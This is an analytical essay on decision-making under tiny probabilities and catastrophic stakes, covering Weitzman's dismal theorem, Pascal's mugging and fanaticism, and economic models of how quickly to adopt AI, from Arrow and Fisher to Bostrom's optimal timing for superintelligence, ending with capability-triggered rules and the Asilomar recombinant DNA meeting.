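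Physicists later made a stronger safety case for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, where the main fear was black holes, by using several arguments that did not all depend on the same theory. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. Even independent arguments do not support a figure that low, because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is far larger.

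The hardest number to estimate is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. If the reader had put it at 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 1,000, the possibility of a flaw would have made almost no difference. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody knows this probability well for colliders, and they hold that anyone who assumes a very low value should justify it. That is reasonable when scientists have described how the disaster could happen. When they haven't, an action may be as likely to prevent a disaster as to cause it. Ord and colleagues give the example of dropping a pencil, which is no more likely to end the world than not dropping it.

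As the stakes rise, a regulator can rely less on a single safety study. If expected harm must stay constant, then after ten doublings of the possible harm, a tolerable probability of 1 in 1,000 falls to about 1 in a million. A study with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw cannot show that a technology meets this limit unless a regulator has some other reason to think disaster unlikely.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

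Even a sound model may depend on a quantity that nobody can measure well. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) showed that uncertainty about how widely outcomes vary can overwhelm a cost–benefit analysis, a result he called the dismal theorem.

1. Set consumption today at 1, and let C be consumption in the distant future after subtracting climate damage. An extra unit of future consumption is worth C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much when consumption has fallen by half, and 10,000 times as much when it has fallen to a hundredth.

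2. Let Y be the natural logarithm of C. The amount that people should give up now to secure one extra unit in the future is proportional to the average of e^(−ηY) over all possible futures.

3. If Y follows a bell curve with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s, this average is e^(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite.

4. In practice nobody knows s, and economists have to infer it from a limited number of observations. Averaging over the values of s that might be correct turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution. The two look much alike in the middle, but the Student-t has "fat tails", which means that the probability of an extreme outcome falls much more slowly as the outcome gets worse.

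5. As Y falls, the value of an extra unit grows exponentially, while the probability shrinks only as a power of Y. Exponential growth eventually outruns any power, so the average is infinite however many observations there are, as long as the number is finite.

Weitzman removed the infinity by assuming that consumption cannot fall below a minimum, and he did not conclude that people should give up everything to prevent climate change. He linked the minimum to how much people would pay to reduce the risk that civilisation ends. If η is 2 and this value is 100 times annual consumption per person, the minimum is about 0.01 of current consumption, and an extra unit of consumption at that level is worth 10,000 times as much as today. If the value is 1,000 times annual consumption, the minimum is about 0.001, and an extra unit is worth a million times as much. The analysis now gives a finite answer,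 but the answer can depend heavily on this value, which nobody knows.

Estimates of the chance of disaster improve slowly as evidence accumulates, because disasters are rare and most observations are of ordinary outcomes. For climate change, Weitzman averaged the results of 22 studies and added a rough allowance for gases that warming itself would release. He estimated a 5 percent chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the world by more than 10°C, and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures extremely crude and considered the lack of better ones part of the problem.

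### Nordhaus's reply

The economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under narrow conditions, though he credited Weitzman with an important point about how analysts choose probability distributions.

Nordhaus worked out a simpler version in a later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). Suppose the probability density of consumption, C, is proportional to C^k near zero, so a low k means a fat tail. The average value of an extra unit of consumption is then finite if η, the measure of risk aversion, is less than k + 1. It is therefore infinite only if the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk.

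Nordhaus also objected to assuming that zero consumption is infinitely bad. If deflecting an asteroid cost $10 trillion, Weitzman's original assumption would imply that people should pay this even if the chance of an impact were 10^−20, which no society would do. He added that the theorem doesn't imply any particular policy. If no policy could stop the very worst asteroids, their effect on expected losses would be irrelevant to the choice between policies.

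To estimate how fat the tail is, Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He took 3 as a typical value of k and concluded that η would have to be at least 4 for the theorem to hold, which is higher than economists normally observe. The threshold should be about 3, because he estimated the exponent for the probability that consumption falls below a given level, which is one higher than the exponent for the density. For falls of more than 70 percent, the exponent was only 2.36, with a standard error of 0.75, which does not clearly rule out the theorem at η = 2, the value Weitzman used. National collapses are also an imperfect guide to a global one, in which no other country could send help.

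Nordhaus also argued that ice-core records put an upper limit of about 12°C on the warming from doubled carbon dioxide, which would rule out an infinite result. But Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already answered that a limit on temperature does not usefully limit the damage, which could still be as large as the value of civilisation. He added that he cared more about the uncertainty than about the mathematics he used to express it. Different damage formulas can give similar estimates for small amounts of warming but enormously different ones for large amounts.

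Nordhaus is right that the infinite result depends on special assumptions, but Weitzman's practical warning holds without it. Nordhaus distinguishes cases where extreme outcomes greatly change the best policy from cases where no best policy exists. He gives the example of a planner who decides how far buildings must be from a geological fault. If the safe distance is 100 metres for the worst earthquake in 100 years and levels off at 300 metres as the planner considers ever rarer ones, the analysis works, but a planner who ignored the rare earthquakes would have allowed buildings too close to the fault.

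### When enormous stakes dominate every decision

Reasoning from expected harm can also lead to strange conclusions when the probabilities are known and the stakes are finite. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) assumed that the local supercluster of galaxies has about 10^13 stars and that each could support 10 billion people. On those assumptions, every second of delay in settling these stars loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

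Bostrom concluded from this that someone who wants to maximise the total number of good lives should put safety far ahead of developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay wastes only a small part of the future, while extinction wastes all of it. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

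By the same arithmetic, reducing the risk by one in a billion is worth a year's delay. If the delayed technology included cures for common diseases, millions of people could die because of that delay, and nobody could measure such a small change in risk to check that the delay had achieved anything. Bostrom's conclusion also depends on counting people who might never exist. If we count only people who are alive now or who will exist anyway, extinction is still a disaster, but delay matters much more. People alive now might die before a technology that could have saved them arrives, so Bostrom thought someone with this view would have to balance speed against safety.

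Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, took this reasoning to an absurd extreme. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do so at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal can expect to gain 100 days for the one he gives up, so he hands over the wallet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had invented and named the problem in 2007. In his version, according to EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people, so the problem applies to precaution as well as to gain.

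Pascal could have refused by becoming more sceptical as the offer grew, as he does earlier in the story when he doubts that the mugger has 20,000 livres to give him. But this works only if the probability he assigns to getting the reward falls at least as fast as the reward grows, and it is hard to justify such a rule in every case. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the mugger's magic with plausible claims about humanity's long-term future. The new mugger asks for a drink in a pub and relies on the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect that future.

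### Fanaticism and its alternatives

In philosophy, "fanaticism" is the view that Pascal's reasoning was correct in principle. On this view, any certain good is worth giving up for any nonzero chance of another good, if that other good is large enough. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defence of fanaticism*, accepts that this sounds wrong but argues that rejecting it is worse.

One of his reasons concerns trade-offs that most people would accept. Suppose someone can save one life for certain, or ten lives with a probability of 99 percent. The second option seems better, and saving 100 lives with a probability of 98 percent seems better still. Each further step multiplies the number of lives by ten and reduces the probability by a hundredth of its value. After about 1,375 steps, the probability is one in a million and the number of lives has more than 1,300 digits. Anyone who prefers each option to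 the one before, and whose preferences are consistent, must prefer the last to the first. Anyone who wants to avoid fanaticism therefore has to refuse at least one of these trades, although each looks excellent.

Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on remote events they cannot affect, including some in ancient Egypt. According to *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, rejecting fanaticism in every case conflicts with very plausible principles, such as the principle that preferences should not be circular. The paper recommends an intermediate position on which a person need not rank every long shot against every certain good. This position avoids both extremes but gives regulators no answer in the cases where they most need one.

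The philosopher Bradley Monton proposed in 2019 that people should ignore very small probabilities, an approach called "Nicolausian discounting" after the eighteenth-century mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. It lets Pascal refuse the mugger, because he can treat a probability of one in 10 quadrillion as zero. It also matches how people behave. For example, they don't plan their days around the chance of being hit by a meteorite.

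Ignoring small probabilities also has drawbacks. Barrington (2022) explains in *Deontological decision theory* that someone who excludes small risks becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one. If a regulator ignores probabilities below one in a million, the highest probability she tolerates will halve each time the harm doubles, until it reaches one in a million. After that, she will not become any more cautious, even if the harm doubles another 20 times.

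Whether a risk seems small enough to ignore also depends on how someone groups the risks. Suppose that 1,000 factories each have a one in two million chance of causing a disaster this year. A regulator who ignores risks that small will ignore every factory if she considers each one separately, even though the chance that at least one causes a disaster is about 1 in 2,000. To consider them together, she needs a rule for which risks to group. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule of this kind either leads back to fanatical choices or produces circular preferences.

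Another remedy, one of the main responses listed in the essay *Expected Value Fanaticism*, is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be. This resembles Nordhaus's suggestion that near-zero consumption is extremely bad but not infinitely bad. The limit stops the mugger because he cannot keep raising his offer. However, once a disaster is close to the limit, doubling its size hardly strengthens the case for preventing it. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas describe a general choice between timidity, which means refusing excellent trades like those in Wilkinson's series, and recklessness, which means risking everything on long shots. They also set out versions of both for harms, where recklessness means accepting a certain and serious loss to remove a minute chance of an enormous one.

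No existing proposal avoids all of these problems. Regulators should be most suspicious of an argument when its conclusion depends on a probability too small for anyone to estimate, because that is when the sceptic and the fanatic disagree most and evidence is least able to settle their disagreement.

### Whether the probabilities for AI are tiny

Some critics compare fears of an AI catastrophe to Pascal's mugging. Many advocates of caution reply that their probabilities are too high for the comparison to hold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Even the lower figure is about 1 in 260, compared with the one in 10 quadrillion that Pascal assigns in the thought experiment.

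*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this reply and compares warnings about AI with those engineers gave before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986. Its principle is that the larger the possible disaster, the less likely it needs to be before people should take a warning seriously. The engineers had no large statistical trials either. Risk managers often have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities based on expert judgement, and they cannot avoid the problem by doing nothing, since that is also a choice.

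A single action may remove only a small part of the total risk. If the total risk is 3 percent and a new safety rule removes a thousandth of it, the rule has about a 1 in 33,000 chance of preventing the harm. Ordinary safety decisions deal with probabilities this small and smaller. An EA Forum post compares working on such problems to voting, since one person's vote is unlikely to change the result but few people would call voting a Pascal's mugging.

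Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's effects to spread slowly, object that the estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. In a 2024 essay they argued that forecasters can usually justify a probability either by counting similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, or by using a well-tested theory, as astronomers do with asteroids. Neither method works for human extinction caused by AI, because it has never happened and no theory predicts how often it would. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which a precise figure can make look more scientific than it is.

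A forecaster's good record on other questions does not solve this problem. Forecasters often score themselves by the square of the difference between the probability they gave and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Someone who gives a 1 percent chance to an event that doesn't happen is penalised by only 0.0001, almost the same as someone who gave it one in a million. It would take a very large number of forecasts to show which of them judges rare events better. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and should not restrict AI development on the basis of these estimates.

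Their criticism is a good reason not to treat 3 percent as a measurement, but it does not show that the true figure is tiny. The formula from *Probing the Improbable* shows how much doubt should lower a high estimate. Suppose an argument implies a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, but a reader thinks the argument is 90 percent likely to be wrong and would put the risk at 1 percent if it is. Her overall estimate is then 0.1 × 50 percent plus 0.9 × 1 percent, or 5.9 percent. To reach one in a million, she would need strong evidence that AI is safe, which doubts about the forecasters do not provide.

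How much the disagreement matters depends on the decision. If a minor precaution, such as requiring developers to report accidents, is worth adopting whenever the risk exceeds 1 in 64,000, the median specialist and the median superforecaster should both support it. If halting development is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds 1 percent, only the specialist should support a halt. A government would then be making a drastic decision based on the difference between 3 percent and 0.38 percent, and neither group's record on other questions shows that it can judge such probabilities that accurately.

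## Economic models of how fast to proceed

A government that cannot tell whether a risk is 3 percent or 0.38 percent may know more in a few years, but until then it has to decide how fast to let the technology develop and spread. Economists have studied this kind of decision since the 1970s. Their answers depend mainly on whether people can undo the decision and how they learn whether the technology is harmful.

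### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that even a risk-neutral planner should be more reluctant to make an irreversible choice if she expects to learn more later. Arrow and Fisher were writing about the development of natural areas. Suppose, for example, that a country can flood a valley to build a dam.

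The dam would permanently flood the valley and bring a benefit of 10 in the first period. In the second period, it has a 60 percent chance of bringing another 30 and a 40 percent chance of causing a net loss of 40 because the valley turns out to have been precious. The country will learn which is true at the end of the first period, whether or not it builds.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
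|---|---|---|
| Never build | 0 | 0 |
| Build now | 10 + 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 40 | 12 |
| Wait, then build only if the valley is not precious | 0.6 × 30 | 18 |

Building the dam now is better than never building it, so it would pass a simple cost–benefit test. Waiting is better still, because the country gives up a benefit of 10 but avoids an expected loss of 16. That 16 is the option value, the value of keeping the choice open until more is known.

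Waiting is worthwhile only if the choice is irreversible and more information will arrive. If the country could remove the dam and restore the valley for free, it should build at once, for an expected value of 28. If it would learn nothing by waiting, a dam built in the second period would be worth only 2 on average, so it should still build now.

Growth strengthens the case for waiting. If every second-period figure is multiplied by g, the advantage of waiting is 16g − 10, which rises from 6 when g is 1 to 54 when g is 4. It rises even though harms and benefits grow equally, because the reward for starting early stays at 10. The 10 would also have to include any permanent losses from delay, such as deaths among patients waiting for a medicine.

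### When expected learning justifies more caution

The dam is an all-or-nothing choice. Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich (2000) studied a choice of degree, in which a society decides how much to consume of a product whose accumulated use may do damage later. Scientists will learn more about the damage before the second period. The prospect of better science justifies consuming less today only if

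−u‴/u″ ≥ 2 × (−u″/u′)

Here u is the utility of consumption, and the dashes mark its derivatives. The left side is absolute prudence, which measures how strongly uncertainty about the future makes people save. The bracketed term on the right is absolute risk aversion. For the utility functions economists use most often, the condition reduces to η ≤ 1, where η is the measure of risk aversion in Weitzman's theorem.

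To see why in a simplified example, suppose a society can use 100 units of a product in total, now or later. Without research, it would use 50 in each period. Research would let it avoid the most harmful uses, so each unit saved for later would bring twice as much consumption. With research, the society should use only 33 units now if η is 0.5, still 50 if η is 1, and 59 if η is 2. Research makes saved units more productive, which is a reason to save more of them, but it also makes the society richer later, which is a reason to save fewer. The second reason is stronger when η is above 1.

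Weitzman used a value of 2, and economists commonly use values above 1. With such values, the expectation that scientists will soon know more is by itself a reason for slightly less caution today, so the argument for waiting has to rest on irreversibility.

### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) applies these ideas to a technology that every sector of the economy can adopt.

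1. Each sector uses either an old technology or a new one, and the new one's productivity grows faster.

2. The new technology may have a disaster in store, in which people discover that it has very harmful uses. After a disaster, each sector still using it suffers yearly damage in proportion to the technology's productivity.

3. Some sectors cannot switch back.

4. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there will not be one. This learning takes place whether or not anyone has adopted the technology.

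The planner should adopt the new technology in a sector once the extra output today exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back if a disaster occurs. That loss is the yearly chance of a disaster, times the chance that the sector cannot switch back, times the present value of the resulting losses. At first the technology is barely better than the old one and the chance of disaster is high, so no sector should adopt it. Sectors with little potential for damage adopt it first, and the rest follow as confidence grows that a disaster is unlikely. Adoption is gradual and usually speeds up over time.

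In an illustrative example, Acemoglu and Lensman assumed a 20 percent chance that a disaster lies ahead, with an average wait of 20 years if it does. They also assumed that half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and that yearly damage would range from one to five times a sector's output. By Bayes's rule, the chance that a disaster still lies ahead falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without one and 3 percent after 40.

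They assumed a discount rate of 4 percent and growth of 2 percent for the old technology, then compared two growth rates for the new one. They report full adoption after about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 years at the higher. Their formula also gives the earlier stages of adoption.

| Growth of the new technology | First sector adopts | Half have adopted | All have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
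| 2.6% a year | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 |
| 3.8% a year | Year 9 | Year 48 | Year 59 |

Adoption of the faster-growing technology starts sooner, because the technology soon outperforms the old one, but finishes 16 years later. The present value of a yearly loss that grows at rate g, discounted at rate ρ, is its first-year size times 1/(ρ − g). With a discount rate of 4 percent, that multiple is 71 at 2.6 percent growth and 500 at 3.8 percent, so being trapped with the loss is about seven times as bad at the faster rate. The benefits also last indefinitely, but a delay forfeits only a few years of them.

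The result depends on strong assumptions. In the published abstract of Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), damages must be large as well as proportional to productivity. The 2023 abstract did not require them to be large. With a discount rate of 5 percent instead of 4, the same formula gives full adoption after about 32 years for the faster technology and 36 for the slower one, which reverses the order. The model's growth rates are also far below those of AI capability. Productivity that grows 3.8 percent a year takes 18 years to double, and the model breaks down if growth exceeds the discount rate, because the sums become infinite. The model can therefore help in analyzing harms that keep pace with economic output, but is of little use for harms that double every four months.

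A second finding, which does not depend on these numbers, is that companies adopt too early, and sometimes in the wrong order, because they bear only part of the damage from a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. Taxing each sector separately could correct this, but governments rarely know enough to set the rates. A uniform tax delays adoption everywhere without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve on an unregulated market by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaving the others free.

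### Learning by using the technology

The assumption that people learn just by letting time pass is doubtful for many products. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that harm is discovered only through use. In its two-period model, a planner chooses what share of the economy adopts AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals that share, so full adoption reveals for certain whether AI is harmful, while no adoption reveals nothing.

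Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4. The planner gives the second period a weight of 0.9. If she could learn nothing, she should adopt AI only when the chance of harm is below 25 percent. The table gives the best level of adoption in the first period, calculated from the payoffs in Gans's model.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
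|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full | Full | Full |
| 20% | Full | Full | 69% |
| 27% | None | Full | 45% |
| 35% | None | Full | None |
| 45% | None | None | None |

When adoption is reversible, the planner should accept an expected loss in the first period to learn. With benefit b, damage d and weight v on the second period, full adoption is worthwhile if the chance of harm is at most (1 + v)b/(d + vb), which is 39 percent here. (Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoff he derives gives a plus.) When adoption is irreversible, an optimistic planner should hold back a little, and a mildly pessimistic one should adopt more than she otherwise would, as an experiment.

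Gans accepts that "lab learning", meaning tests before release, works well for medicines and building materials, but thinks it works less well when the outcome depends on how people respond. A trial might show that AI demotivates students by making their work harder to assess, but miss the new ways of teaching that schools would develop later. AISI's simulated company network was an example of lab learning, but OpenAI built its test for attacks on forbidden targets only after the break-in at Hugging Face.

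His case for speed is persuasive for harms that a country can survive and then stop, but it fails if the first-period damage amounts to ruin. Adoption can also become irreversible through the entrenchment that Collingridge described. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, recounts that early heavy-water nuclear reactors had lower running costs than light-water ones and were probably safer. But submarine designers chose light water, and private companies then developed that design for power stations until the alternatives had fallen far behind. He nevertheless favours making companies liable for harm over banning technologies in advance, because liability makes them account for possible damage while continued use produces evidence.

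### A cap that moves with the evidence

Regulators can learn about a technology from its use and from the passage of time, and companies usually know more than regulators do. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines these features in one model. A company chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and cannot scale it back down. It learns at least as much as the regulator at every point. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it either captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm.

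The regulator first works out what it would do if it controlled the technology, using only its own evidence. Suppose it would allow a scale of 1 in the first year, 2 in the second and 4 in the third, and would stop if warning signs appeared. It then makes this plan the legal cap and charges the company nothing for staying below it. The cap rises over time, so a company that held back one year could catch up the next.

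A company that knows no more than the regulator will go up to the cap, giving society the same result as direct control, but one that has privately discovered a danger may stop at 2. Because the company is more willing to take risks than society is, anything that convinces it to stop early would on average have convinced society too. Society's expected payoff is therefore never lower than under direct control, and Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule guarantees more. They also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only such rule that a regulator would have no reason to abandon partway through.

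Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), helps to explain why a tax may not be enough. In the worst case it describes, each stage without a disaster makes the company just optimistic enough to continue despite a steady tax on development. The harm to society can then be arbitrarily large, whereas a hard limit would stop the company. Koh and Sanguanmoo think this pattern is natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, such as an engineered pandemic.

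The guarantee covers uncertainty about what the company knows and how much risk it wants to take, but not the regulator's own mistakes. If the regulator's evidence wrongly suggests that a technology is safe, the cap will be too high, and the result is guaranteed only to be as good as a misinformed regulator could expect. The model also assumes a single company and a scale that officials can measure. The cap would not apply to a foreign rival, and training compute has become a poor measure of scale as methods have improved.

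In June 2026, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looked premature in hindsight. They argued that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and that scaling had taught people a great deal.

### Extinction against growth

In "The AI Dilemma" (2023), the economist Charles Jones examined how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for wealth, a question these other models don't cover. In his simplest example, AI makes incomes grow by 10 percent a year, and each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction. Society chooses how many years to use AI before stopping for good.

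Society should stop when another year of AI-driven growth is no longer worth the risk. Let V be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. One more year of AI adds 10 percent to consumption and puts 1 percent of V at risk, so society should stop once V reaches 10. Jones starts V at 6. V rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them relative to staying alive. The curvature of utility, η, determines how fast V rises.

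| η | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times as high | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times as high | 2% |

Raising η from 1 to 2 thus cuts the acceptable risk from one in three to about one in 23, although both are ordinary values in economics. When η is 1, utility has no upper limit, so enough extra consumption can compensate for any risk short of certainty. When η is 2, utility levels off. On Jones's starting values, even unlimited consumption would raise yearly utility only from 6 to 7, so society should refuse any one-time extinction risk above one in seven.

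Jones also considers whether AI might let people live longer, which would greatly increase the risk they should accept. People value a second car less than the first, but in his model an extra year of life is worth as much as any other year. The case for taking large risks therefore depends much more on longer lives than on higher incomes, at least for anyone with an η of 2 or more.

### Risk per year and risk per transition

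In Jones's model, society can avoid all further risk by stopping technological growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider a society that is already in danger, for example because it knows how to build nuclear weapons but not how to make their use impossible. If the danger depends only on the level of technology, A, then stopping growth leaves the danger in place forever, and the chance of long-run survival is zero.

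Let δ(A) be the yearly risk at level A and Ȧ the speed of progress. The cumulative risk is

X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

and the chance of surviving is e^(−X). The time that a society spends near any level is 1/Ȧ, so moving faster shortens its exposure. Suppose a dangerous stretch carries a risk of 1 percent a year and takes 50 years to cross, after which the world is safe. X is then 0.5, and the chance of survival is 61 percent. At twice the speed the crossing takes 25 years, and the chance rises to 78 percent. If the technology beyond the stretch is not safer, speed brings no lasting benefit.

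Risk may instead come from the transition itself, as when a laboratory runs a dangerous experiment or a company switches on a new kind of AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this by making the yearly risk proportional to Ȧ^ζ. If ζ is 1, as in Jones's model, each discovery carries its own risk and speed does not directly change the total. If ζ is 2, moving faster makes each step more dangerous. Doubling the speed in the example then doubles X to 1, which lowers the chance of survival to 37 percent.

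Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that richer societies should spend more on safety, because they have more to lose and miss the money less. If governments do this optimally, faster growth makes humanity safe sooner. But they also give an example in which safety policy improves on a fixed schedule regardless of the technology. The yearly risk at time t is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and the denominator reflects improving policy. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total risk over all time, X, is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, X is infinite and humanity eventually dies out.

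That example closely matches the argument's third premise, that institutions do not speed up when technology does. The timeline of the EU's AI Act fits a fixed schedule better than an optimal one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's favourable result is therefore a strong reason to invest in faster government, but weak support for accelerating AI under existing governments.

### Bostrom's optimal timing

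In 2003, Bostrom argued that anyone who counts all possible future people should put safety far ahead of speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only people alive now. About 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so he compares developing it to having risky surgery for a fatal condition.

His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, it could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. With a probability x that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy if

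(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 percent.

Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk over time. In this model, people should keep waiting while another year of research improves their chances by more than that year's ordinary deaths reduce them. A version of this calculation without discounting, starting from a 50 percent risk, gives the following delays.

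| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 9 years |
| 50% | 4 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

A long wait isn't worthwhile if progress is slow, because waiting achieves too little, or if progress is rapid, because a short wait is enough. A 3 percent discount rate lengthens the delays because it reduces the value of distant centuries. But if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, discounting can instead make people more impatient.

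Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system that is capable enough but have not yet released it, because they can then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some, speeding up the earlier stage is worthwhile. When he adds safety tests, the best plan is to let the results determine the launch date, launching soon if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

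Other circumstances favour longer delays. If doctors were about to reduce age-related decline by 90 percent without superintelligence, most people could reasonably wait 50 years for a safer launch. The best launch date also differs between people, because those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds these conclusions reckless. He points out that for some of Bostrom's settings the best choice is to launch at once even with a 95 percent chance of disaster. (This follows from the 97 percent threshold if waiting brings almost no progress in safety.) He objects that the analysis leaves out future generations and largely ignores people's preferences beyond their own wellbeing, such as the concern many have for whether humanity continues after their deaths. Häggström also thinks developers should have the consent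 of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk, and Bostrom does not discuss consent.

The objection about preferences changes the numbers considerably. If someone values humanity's survival as much as 1,400 extra years of her own life, and expects humanity to survive without superintelligence, her threshold falls from 97 percent to 49 percent. At 10,000 years, it falls to 12 percent. Bostrom's paper does not show that people care as little about the distant future as his model assumes, though he could reply that few behave as if they cared as much as these examples suppose.

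The result also depends on how much people value additional centuries. Bostrom uses a curvature of 0.26 for years of life, which lowers the threshold from 97 percent to 93 percent. A curvature of 0.9 would lower it to 30 percent. There is no direct evidence about which figure is right for a 1,400-year life, since no one has lived that long.

Other critics note that a failed launch could be worse than death, for instance if a few people used the AI to dominate everyone else permanently. Bostrom presents his paper as an analysis from one ethical standpoint and leaves the standpoint that includes future generations for later work. Read that way, the paper shows that delay leads to deaths, but not that governments should accept the risks that his analysis would justify.

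The economists and philosophers disagree less about mathematics than about the following assumptions.

| Model | Favours going slower if | Favours going faster if |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow and Fisher; Henry | The choice is irreversible and information will arrive without it | People can undo the choice, or waiting teaches them nothing |
| Gollier, Jullien and Treich | η is below 1 | η is above 1 and the choice is reversible |
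| Acemoglu and Lensman | Damage is large, grows with productivity and is hard to escape, and the discount rate is low | Damage is small, or the discount rate is well above the growth rate |
| Gans | Adoption is irreversible and the planner is optimistic | People learn only through use and can reverse adoption |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Time reveals dangers that use would make permanent | Use reveals more than waiting does |
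| Jones | η is 2 or more and AI mainly raises income | η is close to 1, or AI greatly extends lives |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Haste makes each step riskier, or safety policy follows a fixed schedule | Danger depends on the level of technology, later levels are safer and policy keeps up |
| Bostrom | The risk is high and safety improves at a moderate rate, or medicine extends lives without superintelligence | Only existing people count, and safety research is either very slow or very fast |

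## Rules that tighten as capability rises

The cap that Koh and Sanguanmoo derived rises or falls with the regulator's evidence, so someone must decide which evidence will change it. One method is to write a conditional rule in advance, under which a developer must take a stated precaution before going further if tests show that its technology has a particular dangerous capability. The slow drafting and debate then happen before the danger arises, and the precaution doesn't apply to technologies that never become dangerous.

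### Setting the trigger

Such a rule needs a test of capability, a trigger, and a precaution that takes effect at the trigger. It also needs a margin, because capability keeps growing between one test and the next and while the developer puts the precaution in place. Suppose that tests are I months apart, that preparation takes P months and that capability doubles every T months. If C* is the dangerous level, the trigger should be no higher than

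C* × 2^(−(I + P)/T)

| Time between tests | Preparation time | Trigger if T is 7 months | Trigger if T is 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 82% of the dangerous level | 71% |
| 3 months | 3 months | 55% | 35% |
| 6 months | 12 months | 17% | 4% |

If capability doubles every four months, a government that needs 24 months to act must start when capability reaches 1.6 percent of the dangerous level. If the rule already exists, and testing and preparation take three months each, the precaution can wait until 35 percent, when people can act on much stronger evidence. But if users later get twice as much out of a system as the testers did, the trigger should be half as high.

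### Recombinant DNA

Biologists tried graded precautions in the 1970s, when they learned to splice genes from one organism into another. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes for toxins or tumour viruses would escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments. About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume if containment matched the estimated risk.

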